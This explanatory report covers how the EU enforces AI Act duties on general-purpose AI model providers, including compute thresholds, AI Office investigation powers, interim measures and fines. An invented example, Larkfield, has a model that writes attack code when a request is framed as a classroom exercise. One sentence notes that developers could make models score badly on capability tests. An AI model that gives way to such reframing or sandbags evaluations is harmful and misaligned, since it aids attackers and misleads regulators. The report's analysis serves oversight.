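# Enforcing obligations on general-purpose AI models: timelines, evaluator independence and information-sharing

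## General-purpose AI rules and who enforces them

A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and that companies can build into many products. *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a research note for the European Parliament (Marcelin, 2026), gives OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral Large 3 as examples. Several governments now put legal duties on the companies that develop such models. The European Union did so in its AI Act of 2024, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has been able to investigate and fine those companies.

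### Models, systems and providers

The AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that shows "significant generality", can competently do many distinct tasks, and can be integrated into a variety of other companies' products, regardless of how it reaches the market. The definition appears beside *Recital 97* on a website where the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, publishes the Act. It excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before release. Because the definition contains no numerical threshold, the Commission has issued guidelines with a rule of thumb based on how much computation went into training.

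The Act treats the model separately from the "AI system", which is roughly the finished product, such as a chatbot, a tool that ranks job applicants, or a medical scanner's software. It regulates systems by use, banning a few uses, putting heavy requirements on high-risk ones, and requiring little or nothing of the rest. This depends on knowing what the product is for, so it works badly for a model that one customer puts into a tutoring app and another into a bank's fraud checks. According to the legal commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, the Commission's first draft of the Act had no rules for such models, and rules were added only after generative AI had spread. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* (2024), a guide from an association of privacy professionals, describes the model chapter as a deliberate departure from the approach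 in the rest of the law. Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's binding articles, gives legal certainty as the reason for treating models separately.

Rules on the model also help companies that build on it, by making the developer tell them how the model was trained and what it does badly. These companies usually can't see this for themselves, yet they still have to meet their own legal duties.

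The developer is normally the "provider". The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur quotes the full definition, under which a provider is a person or body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark, for payment or free of charge. A provider does not need an office in the EU. A downstream provider is a company that builds its own AI product on another company's model. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that a firm can be both a model provider and a system provider, in which case it has duties at both levels.

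According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, "placing on the market" includes offering a model through downloads, cloud services or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. The FAQ says a company that keeps its model in-house can also come under the rules if it uses the model in processes essential to a product or service for others, or in ways that affect people's rights in the EU.

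Most companies that adapt an existing model are not subject to the obligations on providers. Under the Commission's interpretation, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used for the original, and even then it has to document only its own changes.

### What providers must do

Some duties apply to every provider, and others only to providers of models with systemic risk. These are the most capable models, which the Act identifies mainly by the amount of computation used to train them. The table follows the Commission's FAQ.

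| Duty | What the provider does | Who owes it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Keeps a current file on the model's architecture, training, testing, computing resources and energy use, and gives it to the authority on request | All providers, with an open-source exemption |
| Information for downstream providers | Gives companies that build on the model an account of its intended tasks, technical requirements, inputs and outputs, and training data | All providers, with an open-source exemption |
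| Copyright policy | Adopts a policy for following EU copyright law, including respect for rights holders who have opted out | All providers |
| Training-data summary | Publishes a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training | All providers |
| EU representative | Appoints a representative in the EU before release | Providers outside the EU, with an open-source exemption |
| Notification | Informs the Commission that a model meets, or will meet, the computing threshold | Systemic risk only |
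| Evaluation | Tests the model with standardised methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave) | Systemic risk only |
| Risk reduction | Assesses and reduces large-scale risks from the model's development, release or use | Systemic risk only |
| Incident reporting | Tracks serious incidents and reports them, with possible corrective measures | Systemic risk only |
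| Cybersecurity | Protects the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and misuse | Systemic risk only |

The open-source exemption applies only if the licence lets anyone use, change and distribute the model without payment, the provider publishes the model's parameters and architecture, and the model does not carry systemic risk.

Some of these duties are much easier for an outsider to check than others. An official can easily check whether a training-data summary exists, and can read it. It is much harder to tell whether a provider has adequately reduced the risk that its model helps someone mount a cyberattack, because the provider's paperwork may not settle the question and someone may have to test the model. This is why the hard questions about enforcement mostly concern the systemic-risk duties. The legal wording adds to the difficulty, since "adequate" and "state-of-the-art"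 leave a lot to judgement.

### The Commission, the AI Office and national authorities

*Article 88*, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, gives the Commission exclusive power to supervise and enforce the rules on general-purpose models, and requires it to entrust the work to its AI Office. National authorities cannot open their own cases against model providers under these rules, but they can ask the Commission to act where that is necessary and proportionate to help them with their own work.

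For AI systems the arrangement is mostly the reverse: national market surveillance authorities, the bodies that check products already on sale, supervise them. There are two main exceptions. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, and the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, gives the AI Office exclusive power over systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, or belongs to the same corporate group as the developer. It gives the office the same power over systems inside very large online platforms and search engines. Several kinds of system stay with national authorities even when one firm makes both layers, among them systems for critical infrastructure and for the administration of justice. (The EU's own institutions answer to a separate body, the European Data Protection Supervisor.)

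Suppose a Spanish start-up builds a recruitment tool on an American company's model. A Spanish authority supervises the tool, and the AI Office supervises the model. If the American company sells a chatbot that runs on the same model, the AI Office supervises the chatbot too. If the Spanish authority suspects that the model is causing the recruitment tool to discriminate, it has to raise the matter with the AI Office.

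The European Commission's *Recital 162* justifies centralising enforcement as a way to make best use of expertise and synergies at EU level. The record of national authorities gives this some support. Member States had to designate their authorities and single points of contact by 2 August 2025, but Marcelin found that the Commission's list included only eight of the 27 contact points in March 2026. A provider also typically offers the same model across the whole EU, so 27 separate investigations of it would be wasteful at best.

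The drawback is that enforcement of the model rules depends entirely on the AI Office. If it lacks staff or is reluctant to take on a case, no other authority can step in. EU legislators seem to have recognised the problem, because the July amendments require that the office receive adequate resources. But that requirement is "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the money still has to come from the ordinary budget.

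In its August 2026 notice *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the European Commission described a scientific panel of 60 independent experts that supports the AI Office and national authorities. It also named a newly appointed lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford, and announced a secure tool for whistleblowers and a channel for downstream providers to report suspected breaches by the companies whose models they use.

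### The Code of Practice

Because the duties are general, the Act lets providers rely on a more detailed code. The July 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out specific measures a provider can take to show that it meets its duties. Signing is voluntary, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories.

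A company that does not sign the Code has the same legal duties as one that does, but it must explain to the Commission why its own methods are adequate, and the Commission then assesses the explanation. A signatory can instead show that it has carried out the Code's measures. The main benefit of signing is probably that the company knows in advance what the AI Office will look for.

The AI Office could, in principle, find that a signatory breached the AI Act even if it accepts that the signatory followed the Code. In much EU product law, a company that follows an official technical standard has a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities assume its product complies unless they can show otherwise. The July 2026 amendments state that codes of practice under the AI Act carry no such presumption.

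### The procedural regulation

The AI Act sets out the Commission's powers over models in a few articles and leaves much of the procedure to later rules. Those rules are now in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the procedural regulation. It covers how the Commission evaluates a model, including how it chooses outside experts to do the work, and how it runs proceedings that may end in a fine. It adds no safety or transparency duties to those listed above.

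The Commission published a draft of the regulation on 12 March 2026 and took comments until 9 April, as CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) reported. The Commission had planned to adopt the regulation in the second quarter of the year, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026), but did not adopt it until 20 July. The regulation entered into force on 10 August, eight days after the enforcement powers began.

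Two of the comments on the draft set out opposing positions in detail. Uuk (2026), head of European policy at the Future of Life Institute, which works to reduce large-scale risks from technology and wants stronger oversight of AI, endorsed most of the Commission's proposed powers in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*. He also made seven recommendations, mostly to extend those powers or tighten the rules around them. CCIA Europe, a trade association of computer, communications and internet firms, argued in its *Consultation Response* (2026) that the draft gave companies too little protection and in places went beyond what the Act allows.

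Uuk and CCIA Europe disagreed most directly about interim measures, which are urgent orders that the Commission can make before a final finding of a breach. Uuk called them indispensable. CCIA Europe wanted the provision deleted, arguing that the Act grants such powers over AI systems but not over models. The Commission kept it. Both thought the draft's safeguards on the outside experts who test models were too weak. Uuk worried about experts with ties to the AI industry, while CCIA Europe worried about experts who had ties to a provider's competitors or were too close to the Commission.

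### Regimes outside the EU

Two US state laws make useful comparisons. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, puts similar duties on large developers.

Under the US federal framework of June 2026, which is based on an executive order and is formally voluntary, developers give the government access to their most capable models before release. South Korea's AI Basic Act, a national statute in force since January 2026, combines support for the AI industry with safety and transparency duties. The science ministry oversees it.

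### From duties to enforcement

Laws that impose the same duties can have very different effects, depending on what the authority can do when a company falls short. In the EU, providers of newly released models had to meet their duties from August 2025, but for the first year the AI Office had no power to compel them. When that year ended, the duties stayed the same, but the office gained the power to demand documents, test models and impose fines. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, it still prefers to begin with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and to use its formal powers if those fail.

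Anyone designing an enforcement regime for general-purpose AI models has to set rules on thresholds, timing, evaluators and information. Thresholds determine how large or capable a model must be before the law covers it, and how much an authority must show before it can act. Timing rules set when the authority's powers begin and how long each step of a case may take. The choice of evaluators includes who tests the models, how much access they get, who pays them and which ties to industry disqualify them. Information rules cover what companies must report to the authority, what the authority may demand, and how much of it the public gets to see.

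## Size thresholds that decide which models and firms are covered

An authority with limited staff needs a simple way to identify the models that deserve its attention, preferably before anyone can use them. The usual measure is training computation, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A developer can estimate this number before training begins because it has to reserve chips and money in advance.

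Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) makes the case that training computation is currently the most suitable metric for deciding which models need a closer look. It correlates with capability and risk, companies can measure it early, and outsiders can verify it. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study of the same name for the Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, add that it tracks cost, so rules based on it mostly reach well-funded developers. (Lennart Heim co-wrote both works, so they are not independent endorsements.)

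A count of operations is also harder to dispute than a judgement about how dangerous a model is, but it is still an estimate. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), providers may choose their own method as long as they believe the estimate is accurate to within 30%. Erben and colleagues note that the two common methods can give estimates that differ by a factor of two, and suggest treating a gap of more than ten times as evidence of non-compliance. A company whose model is just above a threshold therefore has some room to report a figure just below it.

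### The EU's two figures

The EU uses two thresholds for training compute. The Commission normally treats a model trained with more than about 10^23 FLOP as general-purpose, and its provider owes the basic duties. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP carries systemic risk, so its provider owes the extra duties as well.

Press accounts sometimes misstate these thresholds. PPC Land wrote that language and image models above 10^23 FLOP face the Act's heaviest obligations, but those begin at 10^25 unless the Commission designates a smaller model. PYMNTS included 10^24 in the definition of a general-purpose model, but that number comes from an example in the guidelines.

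The lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, is a rule of thumb in non-binding guidelines. It applies to models that generate text or speech, or that turn text into images or video. However, a model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose even at 10^24 FLOP, while an unusually versatile model below 10^23 may be. The Commission chose 10^23 because developers typically use about that much compute to train a model with a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. But among the eight models in the guidelines' annex, one with 600 million parameters is above the threshold at 1.3×10^23 FLOP, and one with 3.8 billion is below it at 7.5×10^22 because its developer trained it on much less data.

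The higher figure is binding law. It appears in *Article 51*, as the European Commission publishes it.

### Estimating a model's training computation

For most large language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model processes text in fragments called tokens. During training, making a prediction for each token takes about two operations per parameter, and working backwards through the model to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

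Take a model with 2×10^11 (200 billion) parameters and 1.5×10^13 (15 trillion) training tokens:

6 × (2×10^11) × (1.5×10^13) = 1.8×10^25 FLOP

This model exceeds the EU's upper threshold, but it would need more than five times as much computation to reach California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

An authority can check the result against the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. On 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips at 50% of peak speed, the utilisation the Commission assumes in its own examples, the run would take about 42 days. If the provider reported 10^24 FLOP but had rented those chips for six weeks, the AI Office would have good reason to question the figure.

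A model's design also affects whether it reaches a threshold. A "mixture-of-experts" model uses only some of its parameters for each token, and Erben and colleagues count only those. If the example model used a fifth of its parameters for each token, its total would be 3.6×10^24 FLOP, below the EU threshold, even though the model would be just as large.

The guidelines also say which activities count towards the 10^25 threshold. Providers must include the computation they used for fine-tuning and for generating private synthetic training data, even samples they threw away. They can leave out safety testing and failed experiments.

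### What happens above 10^25 FLOP

*Article 52*, on the same Commission website, requires the provider to notify the Commission without delay, and no later than two weeks after the model meets the threshold or the provider learns that it will. The Commission expects providers to estimate training compute before the main training run starts, so the notice may come before the model exists. The notice must give the estimated FLOP to two significant figures and explain the method. A provider whose estimate falls below the threshold must still track the total, because later training can push it over.

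Early notice gives the AI Office time to prepare but very little information about risk. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest two further submissions, one when training ends and another when the model is final.

The provider can try to rebut the presumption by arguing, along with its notice, that the model exceptionally does not present systemic risk, usually because its capabilities fall short of those of the most advanced models. The provider bears the burden of proof and can use benchmark results or, if training has not finished, forecasts of them. It can't rely on its safeguards, because the Commission considers that a model with good mitigations still poses systemic risks, which the provider must keep managing. The extra duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the arguments. If it accepts them, the duties end once it tells the provider, which must notify it again if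 the relevant facts change substantially.

This route may become more important as models grow. The Commission does not treat "most advanced" as a fixed level of capability, and it considers how far a model exceeds 10^25. The example model, at less than twice the threshold, would have a plausible case if the leading models used 50 times as much compute.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as carrying systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel. It must find, using criteria in an annex to the Act, that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. One criterion is reach, and the annex presumes a high market impact once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. Six months after designation, the provider can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons.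 The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk while protecting trade secrets.

### Companies that modify another company's model

Under the one-third rule, a company could use up to 6×10^24 FLOP to modify the example model, or about five trillion tokens of further training, without becoming a provider. The threshold is relative because training a larger model on the same additional data takes more computation, so a fixed threshold would cover people who make modest changes to large models.

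If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the guidelines substitute a third of the relevant EU threshold. For a model with systemic risk, this is about 3.3×10^24 FLOP. A company modifying the example model would therefore face a stricter test because the original developer had kept the figure secret.

A company that modifies a model enough to cross the threshold has light duties only if the original model does not carry systemic risk. If it does, the Commission presumes that the modified version does too, and the company takes on the systemic-risk duties. The Commission thinks few modifications are currently large enough to cross the threshold.

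The rule probably misses some modifications that matter. According to Erben and colleagues, the Chinese company DeepSeek spent about 20% of the computation for its R1 model on later training that improved the model's reasoning. If a different company had done that training on the finished base model, it would have used only a quarter as much computation as the original training, too little to become a provider under the one-third test. Another study in the Joint Research Centre's series proposes judging modified models by changes in their behaviour. This would identify the modifications that matter more accurately, but someone would have to test the models.

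### Revenue tests in California and elsewhere

California's SB 53 combines its 10^26 FLOP threshold with a revenue test. Its most extensive duties, including publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

Suppose a well-funded start-up with no revenue trains a model with 2×10^26 FLOP. If it releases the model in the EU, it has all the systemic-risk duties there. In California it has only the lighter duties that apply to every developer above the computing threshold. California's revenue test spares young companies a compliance burden, but low revenue doesn't make a developer's model safer.

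New York and South Korea also appear to have settled on 10^26 FLOP. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it, set a threshold of $100 million in developer spending on computation. Amendments agreed when the governor signed it appear to replace that threshold with California's revenue test. South Korea's figure is in the decree that implements its AI Basic Act.

### How well computation tracks risk

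One objection to computation thresholds is that computation is a loose guide to what a model can do. Erben and colleagues report that more computation reliably makes models better at predicting text and weakly predicts their average performance across many tasks, but does not reliably predict performance on any single task. This is a problem for regulators, who often worry about particular abilities, such as help with a cyberattack. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, criticises the "unidimensional" thresholds as a significant shift from the AI Act's original technologically neutral approach.

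Developers can also improve a model in ways that the count leaves out. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 work through a problem at length after the user asks a question, and none of that computation is training. In distillation, a developer trains a model to imitate a stronger one, and the guidelines exclude the computation used to train the stronger model. Training methods improve as well, so reaching a given level of capability takes less computation over time.

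These gaps matter less for the leading developers than for companies slightly behind them. Erben and colleagues observe that the industry has tended to put efficiency gains into larger models rather than spend less on computation, so the leading companies still exceed the 10^25 threshold. Companies slightly behind may reach last year's frontier capabilities while staying below it.

The alternatives have worse problems as a first filter. A capability test comes much closer to measuring what regulators care about, but it needs a trained model, and a developer that knows which test decides its legal status has a reason to make the model score badly. User numbers come too late, since a model has no users before release. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* describes a Joint Research Centre study that still proposes user numbers as a key indicator. They are useful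 for harms that come from wide use, such as effects on public opinion, but much less so for a model that one small group could use to cause a catastrophe. Revenue has the weakness shown by the start-up example.

Computation seems a defensible way to decide which models to look at first, provided the authority corrects the result with better evidence. The EU's rules allow for this through rebuttal and designation. However, designation only helps if the AI Office notices a dangerous model below the threshold, and nobody has to tell it about one. Benchmarks could help the office find such models. Erben and colleagues suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for the computation their providers report.

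### Proposals to change the EU figure

The 10^25 threshold dates from 2023, and many more models now reach it. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the experts who drafted the safety chapter of the Code of Practice wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties, and warned that the threshold might soon stop working as intended. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April 2026 that observers expected tens of models to pass it in the coming months.

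Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it twice a year, aiming to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Their main reason is that the AI Office can evaluate only so many models properly, and the current threshold covers older ones that probably don't pose systemic risks. They also consider a threshold that moves automatically, for instance one set at a tenth of the largest known training run. That would keep pace with the industry, but a company's duties for a planned model could then depend on what its competitors had just built.

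The threshold should rise over time if its aim is to track the most advanced models, but fall if its aim is to cover every model with a particular dangerous capability, because training such a model takes less compute over time. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by reference to the most advanced models, which supports raising the threshold. But a model that could help with a serious attack in 2024 can still do so after better models appear, unless defences have improved.

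France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025), which also reported that the Commission would brief member states on its plans that September. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reported that a threshold review was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, based on an account of an internal note. In April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to an update, and the consolidated Act of 27 July 2026 kept the threshold at 10^25. The Commission can change the number without reopening the Act, and Article 51 requires it to do so "when necessary" for the threshold to reflect the state of the art.

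A single increase in the threshold would not keep the number of covered models down for long. Erben and colleagues estimate that training computation for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, computation grows tenfold in about a year and a half, so a threshold of 10^26 would soon cover as many models as the present one does.

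## What an authority must show before it can investigate, restrict or fine

Crossing a threshold determines which duties a provider has. The European Commission must meet a further legal condition before it can demand documents, test a model, take it off the market or fine its provider, and the condition differs for each power. Lawfare describes these powers as an escalating sequence. The AI Office will probably use them in roughly that order, although the AI Act makes one power depend on another in only a few places.

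To see how the steps fit together, suppose an invented company, Larkfield, offers the example model from the previous section (trained with 1.8×10^25 FLOP) across the EU through an API. Larkfield has a worldwide turnover of €2 billion a year. A small firm that builds security software on the model notices that the model will write working attack code if the user describes the task as a classroom exercise.

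### Requests for information

As a downstream provider, the small firm can complain to the Commission if it considers that the model's provider has infringed Articles 53 to 55 of the Act, which contain both the basic duties and the systemic-risk duties (European Commission, *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*, 2026). The Commission can also start an investigation without a complaint.

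The Commission's first formal tool is the request for information under Article 91, which lets it demand the documentation the Act already requires a provider to keep, plus any additional information it needs to assess compliance. The Commission does not have to suspect a breach, but it must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, specify the information, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect or misleading answers. Before sending a request, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue", a discussion in which it cannot compel answers.

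The condition is easy enough to meet that the office can use these requests for routine supervision. Mills (2026) reported in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* that the office sent them to more than 30 companies about a month after its powers began.

In Larkfield's case, the office asks for every test of the model's ability to help with cyberattacks. Larkfield sends a long file showing that the model refused almost all dangerous requests, but its staff had tested only requests that stated the harmful purpose openly.

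### Evaluations and qualified alerts

Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model on either of two grounds. It can check whether the provider complies with the Act if the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient. It can also investigate EU-wide risks from a model with systemic risk, even if it has not sent an information request. On either ground, it must first consult the AI Board, which consists of member-state representatives, but it does not need the Board's consent.

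CCIA Europe argued that access to a model should be a last resort. The Act supports this for compliance checks, where an authority must start with documents, but it sets no equivalent condition for investigations of systemic risk. The omission seems sensible, because a provider with complete and honest paperwork can still have missed a danger.

The Act doesn't define "insufficient", so the AI Office makes that judgement, and a provider that disagrees would have to go to court. Larkfield would struggle to win because its file leaves open a specific question about the model that testing could answer.

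The scientific panel can prompt an evaluation by sending the AI Office a "qualified alert". Article 90 allows this when the panel has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. The panel must describe the facts and explain its reasons. "Reason to suspect" is a low bar, but "concrete" and "identifiable" rule out a general worry that models are becoming too capable.

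An alert doesn't oblige the Commission to act, and the Commission can open a systemic-risk evaluation without one. An alert is probably useful mainly because it puts a reasoned warning from outside experts on record, which makes inaction harder to defend later.

Suppose members of the panel reproduce the small firm's result and the panel sends an alert. The AI Office now has both grounds for an evaluation. It must give the legal basis, purpose, reasons, deadline and possible fines in its request for access. The experts it appoints find that simple rewording defeats the model's safeguards in most of their tests.

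### Measures up to withdrawal and recall

The Commission can then request measures "where necessary and appropriate", under *Article 93*, as the European Commission publishes it. "Request" understates the power, since a provider that does not comply risks a fine. The conditions for the different measures are surprisingly uneven:

- The Commission can tell a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the appointment of an EU representative.
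- It can tell a provider to reduce a risk, but only if an evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level.
- It can tell a provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Article 93 attaches no further condition to this.

Read literally, the wording requires the Commission to have more evidence to impose an extra safeguard than to take the model off the market. A court probably wouldn't accept that, because EU authorities must act proportionately and it is hard to show that a withdrawal is necessary if a milder measure would work. But the wording still gives the Commission a lot of discretion, partly because it doesn't require a breach. The Commission could restrict a model that turned out to be dangerous even if its provider had met every duty.

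Article 93 also seems to have a gap, because its list of duties that the Commission can order a provider to meet omits Article 55, which contains the systemic-risk duties. If Larkfield failed to report a serious incident, the Commission could fine it, but Article 93 doesn't clearly let the Commission simply order it to file the report.

Withdrawal stops further supply of a product, while recall also covers units that customers already have. For a model that Larkfield runs on its own servers, both mean switching off access. If Larkfield had published the model's parameters, it could take down its own copy but not the copies on other people's computers.

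On 11 September 2026, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier answered a question about incidents involving OpenAI's agents by saying that in extreme cases the Commission can "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". He was describing the Commission's powers and did not announce a measure against any company. He also said the Commission was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic. Cornelißen (2026) took the quotation from the news agency AFP for *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, an article on a German AI news site, and judged a recall unlikely but no longer unthinkable.

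### Binding commitments

The AI Office may open another structured dialogue before it requests a measure. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to reduce that risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Lawfare compares this to EU competition law, under which a company can end an investigation by promising to change its behaviour, without a finding that it broke the law.

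Larkfield might offer to retrain the model's safeguards, monitor for attack-related use and let outside experts repeat their tests in three months. This would probably reduce the risk sooner than a contested order would. But other providers would learn little about what the law requires, because the Commission would never rule on whether Larkfield's original testing was adequate. A vague promise would be worse because, as Lawfare warns, providers would conclude that the office was reluctant to confront them.

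Commitments are only available for systemic risks, so a dispute about a provider's copyright policy could not end this way.

Under the procedural regulation, the European Commission can reopen a case it closed on the basis of commitments if the provider breaks them, if the closing decision relied on misleading information, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly. CCIA Europe had wanted to limit reopening to cases with significant new evidence. However, breaking a commitment is not itself on the Act's list of grounds for a fine, so the Commission would have to show that Larkfield had also breached one of its duties, or persuade a court that a binding commitment counts as a measure under Article 93.

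### The dispute over interim measures

The model stays on the market during this process, so Article 5(3) of the procedural regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market. The case must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission must also make a "prima facie" finding of an infringement, meaning that a first examination of the evidence points to a breach.

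CCIA Europe's case for deleting Article 5(3) starts from the rule that an implementing act can't go beyond the law it implements. If the AI Act and the EU's Market Surveillance Regulation grant such powers only over AI systems, then Article 5(3) creates a power that the legislators never gave the Commission.

Nobody seriously disputes the premise about implementing acts. The argument depends on whether the AI Act lacks the power, and there is reasonable evidence on both sides.

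In CCIA Europe's favour, neither of the two provisions of the Act on which the Commission based the procedural regulation mentions urgent restrictions on a model. One is about arrangements for evaluations, and the other is about proceedings that may end in a fine. By contrast, EU legislators explicitly granted a power to impose urgent restrictions in the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, the EU's main laws on online platforms.

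In the Commission's favour, Article 93 already allows it to restrict or withdraw a model without finding a breach, so Article 5(3) arguably adds conditions to an existing power. The Court of Justice also set a precedent in its *Camera Care* order of 1980, which held that the Commission could order interim measures in competition cases because it needed them to make its final decisions effective, even though the regulation at the time did not mention them.

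The Commission's position seems defensible but far from certain to survive a challenge. Whether interim measures fall under Article 93 also affects whether the Commission can enforce them. Ignoring an Article 93 measure is a ground for a fine, but if interim measures fall outside that article, the penalty for ignoring one is unclear.

CCIA Europe's further objection, that Article 5(3) gives providers no right to be heard, is only partly right. A recital of the AI Act, reproduced by the legal website Springlex (2024), gives model providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the Market Surveillance Regulation. That article normally gives a company at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts. In urgent cases the authority can act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. So Larkfield might get no hearing before an interim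 order, but it should get one soon afterwards. The Commission could have avoided the argument by writing the right to be heard into Article 5(3).

As a fallback, CCIA Europe proposed requiring evidence of a "direct and immediate" risk. This would make mistaken orders less likely, but it could also exclude a case like Larkfield's, in which the model causes harm only if somebody else misuses it.

Uuk supported the power, arguing that failures in a non-compliant model can spread quickly to downstream companies and their users, while investigations of complex models are likely to take a long time. If both claims are true, an authority that has to finish its investigation before acting will often act after the damage is done. Uuk gave no example of delay causing harm, but the reasoning is plausible for a model that thousands of companies use through the same API. A mistaken order against such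 a model would also do more harm, since, as CCIA Europe pointed out, restricting a model could disrupt a wide range of downstream applications.

Uuk also wanted the power to continue after proceedings open, and called the draft's restriction to the earlier phase arbitrary. The restriction seems hard to justify, because evidence of danger can emerge at any point and the Commission will usually know more once a case is under way.

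In the final text, the Commission kept the power but made none of the changes either side wanted. It did not add a right to be heard or the "direct and immediate" test, and it kept the words "before opening proceedings". Uuk had asked for explicit confirmation that interim measures can reach models already on the market, but the Commission did not add it. The wording probably covers those models anyway, because it mentions keeping a model off the market only as an example.

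Once proceedings have opened, the Commission would have to rely on Article 93 to restrict a model, which gives the AI Office a slightly perverse reason to delay opening a formal case. If attackers started using Larkfield's model during the evaluation, the office would want to order a restriction before opening proceedings for a fine. The regulation sets no expiry date for such an order and leaves open what happens to it when proceedings begin.

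### Low and high triggers

The argument about interim measures reflects a more general trade-off. If an authority has to show little before it acts, it can act early, but it will make more mistakes and impose more work on companies that have done nothing wrong. Requiring it to show more makes its cases stronger, but they may come too late.

A simple calculation shows what the right level depends on. Let *p* be the probability that a model is as dangerous as the authority fears, *H* the harm that a restriction would prevent if so, and *C* the cost of restricting a model that turns out to be safe. The restriction is worthwhile on average if

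*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

Suppose a temporary restriction on Larkfield's model would cost its users and the company €50 million if the model were safe, and would prevent €950 million in damage if it were not. The restriction is worthwhile if the probability that the model is unsafe is above 5%. If the possible damage were also €50 million, the authority should wait until the model is more likely to be unsafe than safe.

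On this reasoning, a prima facie standard is appropriate for temporary measures against severe harm, but a permanent withdrawal needs better evidence because a mistake would do more damage. However, nobody knows *H* precisely, so an official who believes in a large enough catastrophe can justify restricting almost any model on very little evidence. Requirements such as "serious and substantiated concern" limit this by making the authority produce evidence about the particular model.

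A law can also require a minimum scale of harm before an authority may act. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*, a US bill proposed by the AI company Anthropic would apply only where 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage are at stake. This would stop the authority from acting on minor problems. But before a model's release, officials would have to forecast the scale of a harm that has never happened, and the company could dispute that forecast for months. US senators have also negotiated a draft bill that would put a duty of care on AI firms and let the federal government block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. What the government would have to show before blocking a model would depend largely on how the bill defined "unsafe".

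A high threshold for restricting a model works only if the threshold for obtaining information is low, because the authority needs evidence to justify a restriction and the provider holds most of it. The EU's rules largely follow this pattern. Article 91 lets the AI Office request information without any suspicion, and the office can use what it learns to justify an evaluation and then a measure.

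### Fines

A fine requires something that none of the earlier steps do, which is fault. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently in doing at least one of the following:

- breaching its duties under the Act
- failing to comply with a request for information, or giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information
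- failing to comply with a measure under Article 93
- failing to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation.

The Commission could require Larkfield to fix its model even if nobody could have foreseen the problem. To fine the company, the Commission would need evidence of intent or negligence. Internal messages in which staff discussed the classroom trick before release might show intent. Larkfield's failure to test for the trick might show negligence if the trick was already well known in the industry.

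The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum when turnover exceeds €500 million. Larkfield's maximum would be €60 million. A start-up with a turnover of €100 million would face a maximum of €15 million, or 15% of its turnover, so the maximum can be a much larger share of turnover for small providers. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Lawfare puts the maximum at more than €9 billion.

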